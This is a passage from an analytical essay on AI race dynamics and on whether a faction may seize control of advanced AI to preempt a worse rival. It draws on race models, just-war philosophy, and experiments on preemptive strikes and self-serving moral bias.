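Faster detection doesn't always help. If each firm has only an 8 percent chance of being reasonable, the two can agree to stop together as long as news that the other has stopped takes more than about 2.3 units of time to arrive. If the delay is shorter, each is tempted to keep going until it sees proof that the other has stopped, and the agreement collapses. Stopping first becomes worthwhile only when the delay falls below about 0.56, so every equilibrium ends in disaster when the delay is between about 0.56 and 2.3.

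Armstrong and colleagues also found that information can be dangerous, in their case information about who is ahead. Tan similarly argues that monitoring calms a race while both sides can see that the finish is far off, but may set off a sprint when one side sees that the other is close. An inspection system would therefore do better to confirm that each side is keeping to an agreed pace than to publish how capable each side's best model is, though it may be hard to reveal one without the other.

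### The cost of racing

Gan tries to quantify the harm from a race with a model of three American labs moving from AI that can automate the work of machine learning engineers to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Gan assumes that racing labs take 18 months and have a 75 percent chance of causing a catastrophe on the way, figures taken from an illustrative scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Under a common rule chosen to maximise their joint payoff, the labs would take 69 months and the chance would fall to 6 percent.

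In the model, the labs go so fast mainly because they are competing for a commercial prize. Racing labs would accept another month of delay only if it reduced the cumulative danger by at least 8.3 percentage points, compared with 0.25 under the common rule. Of the 8.3, 0.25 comes from ordinary impatience. Another 0.5 comes from each lab ignoring the two-thirds of the danger it creates that falls on the other two labs. The remaining 7.5 comes from competition for the prize.

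| | Length | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 18 months | 75% |
| Speed no longer helps to win the prize | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 30 months | 47% |
| Two labs race | 28 months | 53% |
| Four or five labs race | 15 months | 81% |

Competition for the prize accounts for most of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule, but its share depends on the order in which the causes are removed. Removing competition first closes 91 percent of the gap. If each lab first has to count all the danger its own research creates, the risk falls from 75 to 33 percent, and removing competition then closes only the remaining 39 percent of the gap. The two shares average 65 percent, or 44 percent if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75. Gan also sets the strength of the competition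 to make the labs choose the assumed speed, so part of the result is assumed.

The shared danger doesn't cancel out here, because each lab's own research adds to it. A lab that slows down lowers the total risk, but by much less than a rule binding every lab would, since its rivals slow down only part of the way. In a slightly different market, those rivals would speed up. If every lab had to spend 25 percent of its computing power on safety instead of 5 percent, the labs would race harder and the risk would fall only to 54 percent. For similar reasons, Gan expects that the White House Accord of September 2026, which audits safety but doesn't limit speed, won't slow the race.

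These figures also give a rough estimate of how much using a lead for safety work would reduce the risk. A year of delay under a common rule cuts it from 75 to 47 percent, a large reduction if the model is anywhere near right. But the labs get this reduction only if they slow down together, and a rival country 12 months behind would have caught up by the end of that year. The labs would choose 51 months of delay for themselves, which is more than twice the longest lead that Anthropic hopes for, so no such lead would cover the delay without an agreement that included the rival.

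## Moral theory: whether a worse alternative excuses the act

Even if all five premises of the preemption argument are true, it doesn't follow that taking control is right. The game models can't settle whether it is, because they take the players' aims as given. Philosophers have mostly approached this question through the cases of weapons research and preventive war.

### George and the keener chemist

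The best-known example comes from Bernard Williams's half of *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (Smart and Williams, 1973). George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry. He is in poor health and cannot find work, so his wife has to work, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological warfare. George refuses because he opposes such warfare. The older chemist replies that the research will continue anyway and the job will go to someone who has no such scruples and will pursue the work with more zeal.

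Someone who judges acts only by their consequences will tell George to take the job, because his family gains and the research goes more slowly than it would under the other man. On this view George has more than an excuse for accepting, since refusing would be wrong. The preemption argument has the same form.

Williams objects to the idea of responsibility behind this advice. If only consequences matter, people are as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do, so George is as responsible for what the other chemist would do in the job as for his own work. Williams calls this negative responsibility. He thinks that each of us is specially responsible for our own acts, and that a person who must drop their deepest commitments whenever someone else's plans change which act has the best consequences has lost their integrity. Negative responsibility also requires more of George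 the worse the other chemist is. A faction that reasoned this way about AI could justify any act that was less bad than what its least scrupulous rival would otherwise do.

The University of Notre Dame's course page on Williams discusses whether a utilitarian can avoid this result by appealing to remote effects, such as George's misery in the job or the example he would set. Williams thinks neither helps much, because the misery would be irrational by the utilitarian's own standards and an example matters only if somebody will follow it. But examples matter more in AI than in George's case, because rival developers watch each other closely and cite each other's projects as reasons for their own.

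Williams allowed that a worse alternative can sometimes justify a terrible act. Florida International University's *Lecture Supplement* on the essay summarises his companion case, in which either Pedro kills twenty Indians or Jim kills one. Williams thought the utilitarian was probably right that Jim should shoot, though not obviously. But Jim's situation is unusually clear, because the killers are in front of him and the man he shoots would have died anyway. Seizing control of AI resembles this only if a rival is otherwise certain to seize it. If that isn't certain, seizing control takes away a freedom that people might have kept.

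Integrity is also a weak defence against the people most likely to seize control. It gives George a reason to refuse, but gives none to a founder whose deepest commitment is to build the technology first. A more useful objection is that founding a laboratory differs from taking George's job. George would fill an existing job and so keep the zealot out of it. If he instead founded a second laboratory to outdo the zealot, there would be two laboratories doing weapons research, and competition might make the zealot work faster.

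### When everyone says that someone else will

Jonathan Glover examined the general form of this excuse in *It makes no difference whether or not I do it* (1975). Glover observes that most of us don't take "if I don't do it, someone else will" very seriously, but that anyone who judges acts mainly by their consequences will find it very hard to answer. He treats it as one of several arguments about how little one person's act matters, each of which needs its own answer.

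Another such argument is that one person's contribution is too small to count. Glover imagines a hundred armed bandits who raid a village of a hundred people, each stealing one villager's lunch, a bowl of a hundred beans. The next week they have moral doubts, so each bandit instead takes one bean from every bowl. No villager could notice the loss of a single bean, and each bandit goes home believing that he has harmed nobody, but the villagers are as hungry as they were the week before. Glover concludes that when a harm is too small to notice, we should still count it as a fraction of the total harm.

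This doesn't answer the excuse that someone else would do it anyway. If another bandit would have eaten my share, the villagers gain nothing when I stay at home. Anyone who judges acts by their consequences then has to look for side effects, which Glover thinks can be important. He writes that acts of moral independence "help to create a climate where social pressures are less", so a refusal that doesn't help the villagers may still make later refusals easier.

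The excuse also fails when many people rely on it at once. Suppose a weapons laboratory has ten research jobs and there are twelve qualified chemists, four keen and eight reluctant. If the others are all willing to work, any reluctant chemist can truthfully say that the laboratory would fill the job without him. But if all eight refuse, six jobs stay empty, so the eight can't truthfully say the same as a group.

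The replacement also need not be keener. All four keen chemists may already have jobs, so a reluctant chemist who refuses may be replaced by another reluctant chemist with the same excuse. AI companies could be in this position if each of them entered the field out of fear of the others. A chemist who has not asked the other seven whether they would refuse together doesn't yet know whether one of them would take his place.

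### How serious the threat must be

In George's case the weapons work is already going on, whereas a faction that wants to preempt a rival usually has to act on a forecast of what the rival will do, as a state does when it attacks an enemy that has not yet attacked.

The strictest standard comes from an incident in December 1837, when Canadian militiamen crossed into the United States and burned the steamboat *Caroline*, which had been supplying rebels against British rule. US Secretary of State Daniel Webster later wrote that only an instant and overwhelming necessity, with no choice of means and no moment for deliberation, could justify such an act. Bids for control of AI would almost never meet this standard, because a faction has time to deliberate while it builds a data centre and trains a model.

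In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), Michael Walzer thinks Webster's standard is too narrow and replaces its requirement of an imminent attack with a "sufficient threat", which has three parts. The enemy must show a clear intent to injure, it must be preparing actively enough to make that intent dangerous, and waiting, or doing anything other than fighting, must greatly increase the risk.

Walzer's example is Israel's first strike on Egypt in June 1967. Over the previous three weeks, Egypt had massed troops in the Sinai, expelled the United Nations force there and closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli ships. President Nasser had also announced that if war came, his goal would be to destroy Israel. Walzer thinks it unlikely that Egypt meant to start the fighting. But Egypt's regular soldiers could stay on the border indefinitely, while Israel relied on reservists who could not remain in uniform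 for long. He considers the strike legitimate because waiting would have left Israel open to attack at any time.

Advocates of preemption in AI rely heavily on the third part of this test, because they expect a small lead to become decisive quickly, but they have more difficulty with the other two. Walzer says that boastful speeches are not threats, and neither are typical arms-race preparations unless they break a formal or tacit limit. By that standard, a rival's new data centres are not a sufficient threat, though they might become one if they violated an agreed pace of development. An agreement to slow down would therefore give each side better evidence of the other's intentions, even if one side later broke it.

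An advocate may object that rules about war are irrelevant because building AI kills nobody. This objection is good when a faction only wants to keep up or lead, since states may arm themselves without first proving that they face a threat, but it is much weaker when the faction wants to seize control. Walzer permits force when failing to use it would seriously risk a state's territory or political independence, and a seizure of advanced AI could deprive every other state of its independence. A faction preparing such a seizure might therefore give its rivals the same justification for attacking that it claims for itself.

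### People who have done no wrong

Even strong evidence about the future may not be enough to justify a preventive attack. McMahan argues in *Preventive War and the Killing of the Innocent* that we also have to ask what the targets have done to make themselves liable to attack. People are liable to attack if attacking them would not wrong them.

McMahan contrasts two cases. In the first, you will soon be temporarily paralysed, and an enemy has planned in detail to kill you while you are helpless. You have read the plans in his diary, but the police don't believe you and you have nowhere else to go. Killing him first seems justified because he is responsible for the danger you are in. In the second, doctors find that a five-year-old boy has genes that give him a more than 99 percent chance of becoming a serial killer. The boy is at least as dangerous as the enemy, but he has done nothing.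 McMahan allows that it may be permissible to lock him away, as with a quarantine, but it would still be unjust to him, and the people who did it would owe him compensation.

Preventive war usually combines both problems. The political leaders may resemble the enemy with the diary, but an attacker would mostly kill soldiers, who may not know of any plan, and some of whom will have left the army before it is carried out. Conscripts bear very little responsibility even if they stay. McMahan concludes that preventive war can be just in principle, but that states can rarely meet the heavy burden of justification.

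A seizure of control over AI would bind the rival country's citizens, neutral countries and the seizing faction's own public, as well as the rival's leaders. These other people would have done nothing to forfeit a say in their future, and most of them are not even predicted to do wrong. An advocate therefore has to justify the seizure as one would justify quarantine, by arguing that the danger is bad enough to override people's rights. That justification carries a duty to compensate them, which nobody could enforce against a faction that had escaped every check.

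Better decision-making wouldn't remove this difficulty, because an impartial court could be right about the danger and still authorise an injustice to people who had not caused it. In his *Comment on Michael Doyle's Tanner Lectures*, McMahan agrees with most of Doyle's proposals for new laws and institutions to deal with serious but not imminent threats, but says that Doyle largely overlooks an important moral constraint on preventive war.

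### A permission that everyone can use

A moral defence of preemption must also hold when other actors use it. In *Preventive War*, the philosopher David Luban reduces the case for preventive war to the claims that the state is defending something worth defending, namely its own security, and that fighting now is better than fighting later (Luban, 2004). He accepts that both can sometimes be true, but he rejects a general permission to fight whenever they are, because states that followed it would fight too often.

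Luban gives three reasons against permitting preventive war that apply even to states acting in good faith. First, the permission allows more wars. Second, those extra wars depend on forecasts about which reasonable people disagree and frightened people judge badly. Third, the permission turns rivals into threats. If a state may attack a rival because the rival might become dangerous, then the state is already dangerous to the rival, so the rival may attack it, which confirms the state's fear. Luban borrows the economist Thomas Schelling's image of a man who may have to shoot in self-defence to stop his opponent from shooting him in self-defence. India and Pakistan would each have had grounds to attack the other, as would the United States and the Soviet Union if either had seen a military opportunity.

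The same reasoning applies to control of AI, and it can be set out in steps:

1. The proposed permission is that a faction may seize control if it honestly believes that a worse faction otherwise will.
2. The permission has to depend on belief, because a faction can act only on what it believes about itself and its rivals.
3. A faction that claims the permission must grant it to every other faction with the same belief, unless it can point to a relevant difference.
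4. Many factions will have that belief. As McMahan observes of war, most citizens of most countries think that any threat their own side poses is just and any threat it faces is unjust.
5. Many factions may then seize control, and each knows that the others may. This gives each a further reason to expect a seizure and to move first.
6. At most one can succeed. All the others end up under a faction they consider worse, which is what the permission was meant to prevent.

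If the permission has these effects, the factions have reason to reject it by their own values. Suppose five factions are equally likely to win a free-for-all, and each values its own control at −1, a rival's control at −3 and control by no one at 0. The free-for-all is then worth −2.6 to each. A faction that obeys a ban does better than this if the chance that a rival successfully breaks it is below about 87 percent, so even an unreliable ban can be better than a permission that everyone uses.

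This calculation won't persuade a faction that is confident of winning and thinks its own control would be good. If it values its own control at +2 instead of −1, and expects to win 60 percent of the time, the free-for-all is worth as much to it as a ban that never fails. Above 60 percent, it prefers the free-for-all. To reject the permission on moral grounds, it has to consider how the permission looks to factions that expect to lose. A faction that won't do this can't justify its actions to anyone else, even though they may make strategic sense.

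A consequentialist can also object that one faction's decision doesn't cause all the others to adopt its rule. This is partly right. The argument is about what we should permit in general, so a particular seizure might still turn out well. Governments also may not care much what anyone permits. *Striking First* (2003), an essay on the preemptive use of force, says that international law has rarely if ever stopped a government from starting a war. Luban replies that states ignore every theory of just war too often for that to count against any one of them. He would judge a rule by what would happen if most states followed it most of the time, and he thinks the two world wars show what happens when states treat war as ordinary policy.

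Luban's answer is less complete when an advocate of preemption asks how many wars are too many. If delay only makes wars larger, permission to fight early could reduce the total harm. Luban admits that nobody can test this by experiment and relies on history, which provides little evidence about a technology that has never existed. But the advocate needs the same missing evidence to show that seizing control of AI early would prevent worse seizures.

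### Limiting the permission

The best reply to the universalization argument is that permission to take control could be limited to factions that meet public standards, such as a legitimate government accountable to courts and voters. Those standards would provide a relevant difference between factions that may act and those that may not, and a dictator's sincere belief in himself would not give him permission. McMahan offers this reply some support in a chapter note, where he credits Luban with showing that universalization is less straightforward among states than among people, because states are not obviously moral equals.

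Luban defends a limited permission for a state to fight a preventive war against a rogue state, which he identifies by its militarism, an ideology that approves of violence, a record of acting on that ideology, and a growing ability to threaten others. Only the threatened state may fight such a war. He excludes threats to prosperity, since otherwise Japan could have justified its attack on Pearl Harbor as a defence of its access to raw materials. Posner and Sykes (2005) reach a similar conclusion in *Optimal War and Jus Ad Bellum*, using a model of how states decide to use force to argue that it may be proper, under certain conditions, to extend self-defence against rogue states.

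Some of these limits work poorly for AI. The rule against third parties is meant to keep eligible attackers few, but a seizure of advanced AI would threaten everyone, so every faction could call itself a potential victim. Many feared rivals would also not qualify as targets, since a competing company may be careless or greedy without having an ideology or history of violence.

Luban's limit on counting risk is more useful. He accepts that a threat can count as imminent because it is very likely, even if it isn't close in time. Vergara, in *Rethinking Preemption and Prevention*, goes further and distinguishes preemptive from preventive war by certainty instead of closeness in time. But Luban warns against adding up small risks over many years. If the chance of an attack is 10 percent a year, the chance of at least one attack passes 80 percent after 16 years, although in any given year the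 rival probably has no intention of attacking. People who say that somebody is bound to take control of AI eventually may be making this mistake. They need evidence about a particular rival's plans.

Other proposals limit who may decide. According to Kaufman, writing for the Carnegie Council, preventive war can be just if it is necessary and proportionate, but the United Nations Charter reserves the decision to the Security Council. Buchanan and Keohane (2004), in *The Preventive Use of Force*, suggest that a state wanting to use preventive force should first make a contract with a diverse group of other states. It would present its evidence to the Security Council and agree in advance to let an impartial body review the action afterwards. The state would face sanctions if the review went against it, and states that had opposed a justified action could face them too. If the Security Council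 blocked the action, the state could take its case to a coalition of democracies with its own accountability procedures.

This procedure is the most promising answer to the universalization argument because it makes a faction's good opinion of itself irrelevant. It could apply to sabotage of a rival's project, or to a coalition's decision to build a lead that others could still challenge. But it cannot apply to a seizure of control, because the later review deters abuse only if someone can still punish whoever acted.

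The standards also do little good if each faction applies them to itself. An elected government will emphasise elections, a company its safety record, and a government with neither might emphasise the number of people it has lifted out of poverty. All of these are relevant to legitimacy, so each faction can choose a reasonable standard that it meets. McMahan gives an example from the Iraq war. The Bush administration based its claim of self-defence mainly on Iraq's supposed weapons of mass destruction, its recent aggressive wars and its threatening rhetoric. Critics immediately noticed that all three grounds also applied to the United States, but nobody in the administration would have granted Iraq a right to attack first.

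Even Webster's strict test did not produce agreement about the *Caroline*. Contemporaries disagreed over who was right, often along national lines, according to *The Merits of the Case*, an account of the dispute. They were judging a single night's attack on one ship, and most of the facts were known. Factions judging their own fitness to control advanced AI would face a much harder comparison and have much more to gain from a favorable answer.

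A faction can guard against bias in its own favor by fixing the standards before it knows who will meet them, and by letting people outside the contest apply them. It also has to consider whether it would accept those outsiders' verdict if they chose its rival. A democracy might sincerely accept a verdict for another democracy, which suggests that it cares about the standard and not only about winning. If a faction would accept only its own victory, its argument doesn't depend on the standard.

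## Experiments and surveys: fear of a rival and judgement of rivals

In a trust dilemma, people who would prefer mutual restraint act first because they expect somebody else to. Psychologists and economists have found that many people do this in experiments, mostly with volunteers playing for small sums. Separate research on how people judge themselves and their opponents casts doubt on another part of the theory, the assumption that each faction's errors are unbiased and independent.

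### Striking someone who could strike first

In *Preemptive strike*, Simunovic, Mifune and Yamagishi (2013) designed a game in which nobody has a material reason to attack. Two strangers sit at separate computers with 1,500 yen each, and for 60 seconds either can press a button. Whoever presses first pays 100 yen, while the other player loses 1,000 yen and can no longer strike back. If neither presses, both keep all their money. Pressing therefore makes sense only for someone who wants to hurt the other player or expects them to press.

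The experiment also included a version in which only one player had a working button, to separate spite from fear. Half of the 32 players attacked when both players could strike, compared with one of 26 when the other player could not. This is the clearest result in the literature because the two versions differ only in whether players have anything to fear.

Simunovic, in *The Preemptive Strike Game*, a thesis on the experiment, writes that players had "no reasonable expectation" that the other side would want to attack. But half the players did attack, so fear was reasonable. If two players who both attack are equally likely to be faster, a player does better by attacking when the chance that the other will attack is above 18 percent. At the actual rate of 50 percent, attacking was worth about 175 yen more than waiting.

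The same three researchers repeated the game with 176 students at Hokkaido University in *Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* (2017). Each player started with 1,000 yen and stood to lose 500, and only 19 percent attacked. With these payoffs, attacking makes sense only if the other player has more than a 33 percent chance of attacking, so the attackers would have done better on average by waiting. Fear had been justified in the earlier experiment, but players in both experiments had no way of knowing whether theirs was.

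Afterwards the researchers asked players how worried they had been that the other side would press first. Attackers averaged 5.5 on a seven-point scale, and the other players averaged 3.7. Of the 34 attackers, 17 said they would have been happier with mutual restraint than with a successful attack, 12 had no preference, and five preferred the attack. People may invent respectable motives after the fact, so these answers are weaker evidence than the results of the one-button version, but they are consistent with them. Halevy (2017) varied the danger directly and, according to *War or Peace?* (2017), found that people struck more often when they saw a greater risk of attack and less often when they felt hopeful.

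Deciding as a group doesn't seem to stop people from striking preemptively. In *Preemptive Striking in Individual and Group Conflict*, Mifune, Hizen and colleagues (2016) had 399 students play either alone or in groups of three, with five minutes to decide. About 40 percent of individuals attacked another individual, and groups attacked other groups about as often. But groups attacked lone opponents roughly twice as often, which surprised the researchers, who had expected people to fear groups more than individuals. They suggest that the groups had more to lose in total, or that they wrongly assumed a lone opponent would be frightened enough to attack. A powerful faction could likewise be wrong to expect a weaker one to attack out of fear.

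### What players do with a lead

*Trust on the brink of Armageddon* (Abbink and de Haan, 2014) studies a game in which two players build up earnings over many rounds. In any round, either can "deactivate" the other, who loses those earnings, earns much less from then on and can never retaliate. A comparison of four versions of the game found that players did not strike out of pure nastiness, but strongly feared that others would. Mutual trust reduced hostility considerably. Without enough trust, fear could drive up to 80 percent of players to strike, as Abbink, Dong and Huang report in *Arms Races and Conflict* (2019).

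Abbink, Dong and Huang then added an arms race. In their experiment, 228 students at Monash University in Australia played in pairs for 13 rounds. In each of the first 12 rounds, a player earned between AU$1.70 and AU$3.40 from a lottery and could buy one "rocket" for AU$1. A strike cost AU$1.50 and worked only for the player with more rockets. The victim lost everything earned so far and 90 percent of any later earnings. If the two had equal numbers of rockets, a strike ruined both. Neither rockets nor strikes earned anyone money, so players who cared only about money, and knew that about each other, would have bought no rockets and made no strikes.

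| Version | Pairs | Pairs with a strike | Average spent on rockets per player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level start, rockets visible | 29 | 45% | AU$7.22 |
| Level start, rockets hidden | 29 | 10% | AU$7.60 |
| One player starts half a rocket ahead | 30 | 70% | AU$2.43 |
| Half-rocket lead, with trade | 26 | 27% | AU$3.27 |

When both players started level and could see each other's rockets, one pulled ahead in 17 of the 29 pairs. A strike followed in 13 of those 17 pairs, and in nine it came as soon as one player took the lead. The leaders were not in immediate danger. Nobody could buy more than one rocket a round, so a leader could have stayed ahead by buying one every round. But a single strike cost less than two more rockets, so some leaders may have attacked to save money as well as out of fear.

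Most of the students who got a lead used it to destroy the other player, which counts against trusting anyone who promises to hold a lead and use it generously. An advocate could reply that a bigger lead is safer. In the version with a half-rocket head start, seven of the nine peaceful pairs kept a gap of at least one and a half rockets, while 15 of the 21 strikes happened when the gap was half a rocket. However, nine of those strikes came in the first round, before anyone could have built a larger gap, so we can't tell how much the size of the gap contributed to peace.

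Hiding the rockets reduced strikes from 45 to 10 percent, because nobody could be sure of being ahead. In 16 pairs one player had a lead that neither could see, and none of these pairs ended in a strike. But players still spent just as much on rockets. These results fit the race models in which knowing who is ahead is dangerous. They don't conflict with the models in which hidden progress undermines a slowdown, since these players had no agreement to slow down.

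Trade also reduced strikes. In the last version, a pair could agree on how to divide AU$7 in each round instead of taking their lottery earnings, and a strike ended the bargaining for good. Strikes fell from 70 to 27 percent, even though one player still started ahead. Nearly 90 percent of the bargains were even splits. The stronger player could have demanded more under threat, but rarely tried.

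In *Preventive Wars*, Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022) studied a declining power that can fight now or accept an offer from a rising one that will be more likely to win if war comes later. They found fewer preventive wars when the shift in power was smaller, when the rising side could commit itself, when the two sides could communicate, and when they dealt with each other repeatedly. An intelligence explosion would be a bad case on the first two conditions, because the shift in power could be very large and nobody has found a reliable way for the winner to commit itself in advance.

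### Rivals from real countries

Students at Hokkaido University were no more likely to attack someone who preferred a different painter. A group label alone therefore doesn't seem to create fear, but national rivalry sometimes does. *War or Peace?* reports an experiment in which 115 American, 106 Chinese and 99 Japanese students played the button game against an anonymous person from each of the three countries. American students would receive $14 if neither side pressed, $12 if they pressed first, and nothing if the other side pressed first.

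Chinese students attacked Japanese opponents 20 percentage points more often than they attacked other Chinese students, and attacked Americans 12 points more often. Japanese students attacked Chinese opponents 25 points more often than they attacked other Japanese students, and attacked Americans 11 points more often. American students attacked all three nationalities at almost the same rate. In every country, students who expected more attacks from foreigners were more likely to attack them. For every ten more attackers they expected in a hundred, their odds of attacking were about 1.5 to 1.8 times as high.

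Attackers could also switch to a milder measure, a blue button that cost both players the same small amount and ruined neither. In all three countries, most of them switched. These people had attacked to protect themselves, and they preferred a harmless way to do it once they had one. The premise that no milder measure would work was therefore false for most attackers, but only because the experimenters had supplied one that was certain to work.

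In a second study, 127 American adults watched one of two CNN interviews about economic relations with China before they played. Those who saw the gloomier interview attacked Chinese opponents 13 points more often than Japanese ones. Among those who saw the more positive interview, the gap was 3 points, which could easily be chance. The difference between the two groups narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.067). This is only suggestive evidence that talk of a hostile rival makes people more likely to attack. The gloomier interview seemed to increase attacks more by provoking anger about China's rise than by increasing distrust.

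### A technology race with a £2 prize

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested a race instead of an attack. They recruited people online and analysed the choices of 338 of them in 172 pairs. Each player ran a company in a race for "technological supremacy"; the instructions did not mention AI. In every round, both players chose safe or unsafe development. Safe development moved a company forward one step. Unsafe development moved it one and a half steps and earned 1.4 more points that round, whatever the rival did. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last, which gives nine rounds on average. The company furthest ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied companies split the prize.

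The winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. The payoffs below are the points a company could expect over nine rounds if each side always made the same choice:

| Maximum risk | Both safe | Both unsafe | Unsafe against safe | Safe against unsafe |
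|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 5 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 | 5 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 | 5 |

At 10 percent, the players had no good reason to be safe, even jointly. At 60 and 90 percent, these fixed choices form a trust dilemma, in which two safe companies do much better than two unsafe ones, but a company that stays safe against an unsafe rival gets almost nothing.

People chose unsafe development about 56 percent of the time in both the 60 percent and 90 percent groups, though Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted safer choices at 90 percent. The data also did not support their hypothesis that a person's taste for risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, would predict unsafe choices. They had preregistered both hypotheses, meaning that they recorded them before collecting data.

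Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10 percent group after seeing the early results, and its members chose unsafe development 64 percent of the time. The lower risk may explain this, but the groups also differed in other ways, including nationality. South Africans made up 69 percent of the 10 percent group, 23 percent of the 60 percent group and 43 percent of the 90 percent group. The difference between the groups was no longer significant in regressions that controlled for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk.

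The more interesting findings are exploratory: the researchers looked for them after seeing the data. The odds that a player chose unsafe development were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had done so in the previous round. Recklessness may spread from one competitor to another, or some pairs may have been more reckless from the start. When the analysis accounted for each pair's general level of unsafe play, the effect was much smaller and just short of statistical significance (p = 0.057).

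The claim in the paper's title, that falling behind drives unsafe development, has weaker support. The effect applies when both players had chosen safe development in the previous round, and even then it was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). When a player had just chosen unsafe development and the rival had not, the estimates instead link being ahead to more risk. The rules also suggest an explanation other than fear. Only a winner could suffer the setback, so a trailing player who expected to lose could collect the extra 1.4 points a round at no risk.

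Fernández Domingos and Han also built an evolutionary model in which players imitate successful strategies. With strong imitation, always playing unsafe does best when the maximum risk is 10 percent. At 60 percent, the best strategy starts unsafe and then copies the rival, and at 90 percent it starts safe and then copies. This roughly matches the pattern in the data, but the researchers chose the strategies after seeing how people had played.

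The setback in this experiment hurts only the company that took the risk, whereas a disaster with advanced AI could hurt everyone. The experiment therefore doesn't test whether a shared danger deters people from racing, which is where the formal models differ most.

### From volunteers to governments and companies

These attack rates can't be used to estimate how often governments or companies would strike. The players were mostly students or online workers who risked a few pounds or dollars. A government that expected domination would have far more to fear, but it would also have much stronger reasons to hold back, because an attack would kill people and could start a war. Experiments with small stakes can't show whether the fear would outweigh those reasons. Attacks were more common in the Japanese experiment where players could lose two-thirds of their money than in the one where they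 could lose half, but these were separate studies of a few dozen and a few hundred people.

The volunteers also lacked most of what governments and companies use to manage rivals. They usually could not talk, inspect each other, sign agreements or build a reputation. Conflict fell when experimenters allowed trade or communication, so anonymous games played once may exaggerate the danger. But investors may press a chief executive for speed, and voters may press a president to do the same. *War or Peace?* argues that political leaders grow up in the same societies as the people in its samples and have to respond to public opinion. That is plausible, though the paper accepts that partisanship may influence politicians more than ordinary citizens, and that honour may influence soldiers more.

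Role-played AI races come closer to real institutions, because participants can bargain, make threats and break promises as a government or company. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher et al., 2025) draws lessons from such games. But participants do what they think a government would do. If they already believe that great powers always race, they will probably race, and their game will add little evidence that governments would.

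A laboratory experiment can change one thing and hold the rest fixed. The game with one button shows that fear of a rival is enough to make some people attack when they would otherwise leave each other alone. So an advocate of preemption who sees a rival speeding up can't conclude that the rival wants to dominate anyone.

### Whose motives are worse

In 2014, Waytz, Young and Ginges described what they called the motive attribution asymmetry. Each side in a conflict says that it fights out of love for its own people and that the other side fights out of hatred. Neither side recognises how similar the two accounts are.

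Hughes and Stewart (2025), in *The influence of perceived threat on the motive attribution asymmetry bias*, asked whether this bias gets worse when people feel threatened. Their first study surveyed 635 Americans (471 Democrats and 164 Republicans) in December 2018. Some rated how much empathy, compassion and kindness motivated their own party in political conflict, and how much dislike, hatred and disdain did. Others rated the opposing party. Everyone also answered 24 questions about how much the other party threatened their own party's power, resources and values. In a second study, they questioned people again three months later.

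People who felt more threatened rated the other party's motives more harshly, but they did not rate their own party's motives any more kindly. Hughes and Stewart measured how threatened people felt but did not manipulate it, so hostility could have caused the fear. Either way, an advocate of preemption shouldn't count "they are dangerous" and "they are malicious" as separate pieces of evidence, because one belief may have produced the other.

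An accusation of hatred can still be true. *"Ingroup love" and "outgroup hate" in intergroup conflict between natural groups* studied football fans and supporters of political parties, and found that hatred of the other group could be an important motive. How much it mattered depended on how hostile the groups were, whether people were imposing a harm or withholding a benefit, and whether the conflict was about morality. Each side may therefore be right about the other's motives and wrong about its own, but the asymmetry means they can't both be right about everything.

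People also rate themselves as more moral than average when there is no conflict. Tappin and McKay (2016), in *The Illusion of Moral Superiority*, asked online participants to rate themselves and the average person on 30 traits. The main analysis included 270 participants. On a seven-point scale, their mean rating for trustworthiness was 6.1 for themselves and 4.3 for the average person. They rated themselves as less sociable than the average person, so they weren't claiming every good trait.

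Some of this gap is defensible, because we know less about strangers than about ourselves and so have reason to rate them more cautiously. Tappin and McKay estimated how much of the gap this could explain by measuring how similar people's self-ratings were. Self-ratings on moral traits were very similar, because almost everyone claimed to be honest and fair. A one-point difference between a person's self-ratings on two moral traits predicted a difference of about 0.85 points between the average self-ratings on those traits.

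Tappin and McKay found that virtually everyone inflated their moral qualities by more than they could justify, and by more than they inflated their competence or sociability. For example, participants rated the average person 4.44 for "honest" and 3.34 for "deceptive", a difference of 1.1 points. Someone who sensibly used their own character to estimate other people's would arrive at that difference if they rated themselves about 1.3 points higher for "honest" than for "deceptive". Participants' actual self-ratings differed by 3.86 points.

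According to *Self-enhancement in moral hypocrisy*, some research has found no connection between feeling morally superior and behaving morally, while other experiments have found that people act more morally after being made to feel superior. A founder's sincere belief in his own good intentions is therefore weak evidence of what he would do with control of advanced AI.

In these surveys, ordinary people compared themselves with an imaginary average person or a domestic political party. The results can't show that a democracy is wrong to think itself better than a particular dictatorship, which may have a long public record of repression. But most factions would probably believe they were better whether or not they were, so the comparison has to be based on that record.

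### Biased judges in the curse model

In the curse model, errors are unbiased, so the average faction judges a seizure of control correctly. If factions favour themselves, the model understates the chance that one of them acts. Suppose that the five factions from the earlier example don't fear one another, but each overrates the value of its own seizure by one standard deviation of its random error. We can't infer the size of the bias from the surveys, so this figure is only an illustration. A seizure worth −1 now looks worth 0 to the typical faction, so each acts half the time. The chance that at least one acts rises from 58 to 97 percent.

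The correction that Bostrom and colleagues propose also works less well with this bias. A threshold of 1.13 reduces the chance of a harmful seizure to 8 percent when errors are unbiased, but only to 50 percent when they are biased. A faction that corrects for being the most optimistic of five still has to correct for its good opinion of itself, and it cannot infer the size of that second error from its rivals' inaction.

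Factions are also more likely to act when they think worse of their rivals. In the version of the example where factions fear each other, each acts 47 percent of the time if it values a rival's seizure at −1, and 84 percent of the time at −2. Hughes and Stewart's results suggest that feeling threatened might make people think worse of their rivals. If so, a race could push the rate from 47 percent towards 84 percent even if no faction learned anything new about its rivals.

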